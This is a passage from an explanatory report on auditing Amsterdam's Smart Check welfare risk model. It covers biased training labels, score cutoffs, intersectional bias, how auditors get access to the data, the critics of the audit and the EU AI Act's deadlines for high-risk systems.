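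| Whether those affected accept the goal | Independent meetings or surveys before development starts, with the power to publish the results |

In Amsterdam, the judgments came from earlier investigators. An auditor could remove the original verdict and any sign of the applicant's background from a sample of their files, then give the files to new reviewers. If the new reviewers clear many more non-Dutch applicants than the investigators did, the model has probably learned from biased labels. The wording of the question matters too, as the change of rating scale on the home-services platform showed.

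A cutoff can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in treatment. Suppose two groups have average scores of 0.40 and 0.45, and scores in each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. With Smart Check's cutoff of 0.56, the model would flag about 5% of the first group and 14% of the second.

The consequences can also spread to other offices. The Dutch benefits service shared scores from its childcare and rent benefit model with fraud teams and used them to train other models. Çapkurt describes how the accountancy firm PwC later tried to trace what had happened to the people concerned. PwC could list many uses of the scores, but often could not establish whether a score had led someone to stop a person's benefits, which an auditor cannot reconstruct if nobody kept a log.

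Smart Check's designers wanted to prevent debt, but one of the project's goals was for a higher share of investigations to end in rejection. Staff could meet that goal by rejecting people who were entitled to help. To judge whether the proxy served its purpose, an auditor would need to know how many applicants later had to repay money and how many rejected applicants won their benefits back.

An auditor can look for gaming by comparing risk scores with the results of random checks, before and after people learn the formula. If the scores fall but the random checks find as many errors as before, applicants have lowered their scores without making their applications more accurate. If mainly people who can pay an adviser do this, other applicants will face a larger share of the investigations.

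It is hard to recover from a bad score that depends on the past. Smart Check counted earlier benefits, which an applicant cannot undo. Outdated records can have the same effect. Bits of Freedom (2025), a digital rights group, warns that if a municipality fails to record that someone no longer has too much money to qualify for benefits, an algorithm may wrongly classify them as ineligible. In the national benefits system, half of the people in a register of suspected fraud were also on a watchlist, which for a long time sent each of their applications or changes to staff for review.

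Two groups can have the same success rate on appeal even when one has less access to appeals. Suppose a system wrongly flags 100 people in each group. In the first, 40 people appeal and 32 win, while in the second, 10 appeal and 8 win. Both groups win 80% of their appeals, but 68 people remain wrongly flagged in the first group and 92 in the second.

People also need to know that there is something to appeal. Amsterdam told applicants about Smart Check on the application form and let them opt out, but nobody did. They may have trusted it, overlooked the notice or feared that opting out would look suspicious. Çapkurt could not determine whether the city told flagged applicants why the model had selected them. A motion in the Dutch lower house, the Tweede Kamer, asked the government to always tell people when it has used automated risk selection on them.

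### Getting the data

Amsterdam was unusually open and gave Lighthouse Reports the model and its documentation, but data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' records. *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists instead wrote tests, which city staff ran on the real data, and the city returned only totals. The totals covered eight ways of dividing applicants, such as by gender, citizenship and parenthood, at three stages of the project.

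Other public bodies can learn from this arrangement, but it relies on trusting the operator not to return false numbers. Lighthouse saw no sign that Amsterdam had done so, though the city failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly. An independent body that held the data and ran the tests itself would better protect against both problems.

Totals for one characteristic at a time can also hide bias against people who combine several. Imagine four groups of equal size:

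| False positive rate | Men | Women | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No migration background | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Migration background | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Average | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If each cell has the same number of innocent people, separate tests for sex and migration background show no bias. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting could leave this kind of discrimination in place. Testing every combination only partly solves the problem, because the groups soon become too small to test reliably. The Dutch human rights institute recommends leaving out a variable when the statistics are uncertain.

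Auditors also often lack data on protected characteristics, because the law restricts who may process information such as ethnic background. The institute suggests that Statistics Netherlands could sometimes link the records and publish only group results.

Most outsiders get far less access than Lighthouse Reports did in Amsterdam. In an earlier investigation, Lighthouse spent two years pursuing the training data, model and code for Rotterdam's welfare score, according to its *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*. Rotterdam had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups too often. In Denmark, a company that worked on the welfare system cited confidentiality when Amnesty International asked about its contracts, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. A public body can prevent such refusals by putting a right of audit into the contract before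 it buys a system.

### Can an audit make a bad system look acceptable?

De Zwart thought Smart Check was a bad idea however well it performed. The city had carried out bias tests and a human rights assessment, and had planned for the risk that staff would trust the model too much. He thought the city had used every recommended tool and still continued with something fundamentally wrong by judging people on what others had done in the past. He asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

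Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, also heard about the project only in the month the pilot was due to start, after years of development. She worried that the many protocols obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified. Staatscommissie's *Voortgangsrapportage principes voor profilering* (2026), a progress report by a Dutch state commission, similarly found that public bodies across government often present profiling as a technical choice, without an explicit democratic decision about whether it is desirable.

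The city's account of Smart Check supports the critics. *Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the Algorithm Register, states that Smart Check treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics and selects cases better than staff. The entry marks the system as out of use, but it still contained these claims after an update in September 2025, almost two years after the pilot ended. The claims omit the new bias found in the pilot.

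Defenders of audits can reply that this audit helped end the project. Without it, Groot Wassink would have had little evidence of bias, and the model might still be running. The audit also revealed bias among caseworkers that nobody had measured. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct.

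Chen's question is a good reason to audit caseworkers, but it does not show that the city should have continued with Smart Check. A model applies the same bias to every application it scores, whereas caseworkers' biases differ. But a city can measure and change a model more easily than the habits of its staff. Whether a model or caseworkers are better depends on the size of their errors and what happens to the people they affect.

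The critics are right that error rates cannot justify a system's purpose. A city can reduce the risk of false reassurance by letting elected politicians and the people affected debate the purpose first, and by deciding in advance which results would end the project. The human rights institute sets one such limit by barring organisations from using a model that selects a protected group too often without justification if nobody can fix the problem. The institute also warns that technical corrections often fail, and can make discrimination worse, because they ignore its cause.

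### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act classes AI that assesses people's eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk, which would probably include a system like Smart Check. The high-risk category also includes most credit scoring, and AI that allocates work based on people's behaviour or evaluates their performance.

The main duties for these uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, they now begin on 2 August 2028.

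Developers will have to examine their training data for bias, document how the system works, make it keep logs and allow people to oversee it. Public bodies will have to assess such a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, monitor it in use and tell people that they are subject to it. Amsterdam built Smart Check itself, so it would have had both sets of duties.

The Act does not specify which measure of fairness to use or set a maximum gap between groups. For most of the uses described here, developers may check their own compliance. Regulators can demand documents and data, but journalists and researchers get no general right to run tests like Lighthouse's.

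Data protection and equality law already apply to risk profiling. In October 2024, the Dutch data protection authority advised that public bodies may use it without a special law if they meet five conditions. They must look for and prevent discrimination beforehand, keep checking for it, have a person make a meaningful judgment before the score has consequences, avoid other significant automatic effects, and make the profiling sufficiently clear to those affected. Çapkurt considers this advice questionable. The government's lawyers had thought that selecting someone for an extra check based on a profile was probably an automated decision in itself, which would require a specific law.

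The AI Act also takes longer to apply to systems already in use. As passed in 2024, it gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply, or less time if a system's design changes significantly. If that deadline stands, a city that introduced a model like Smart Check in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years before the high-risk rules applied.
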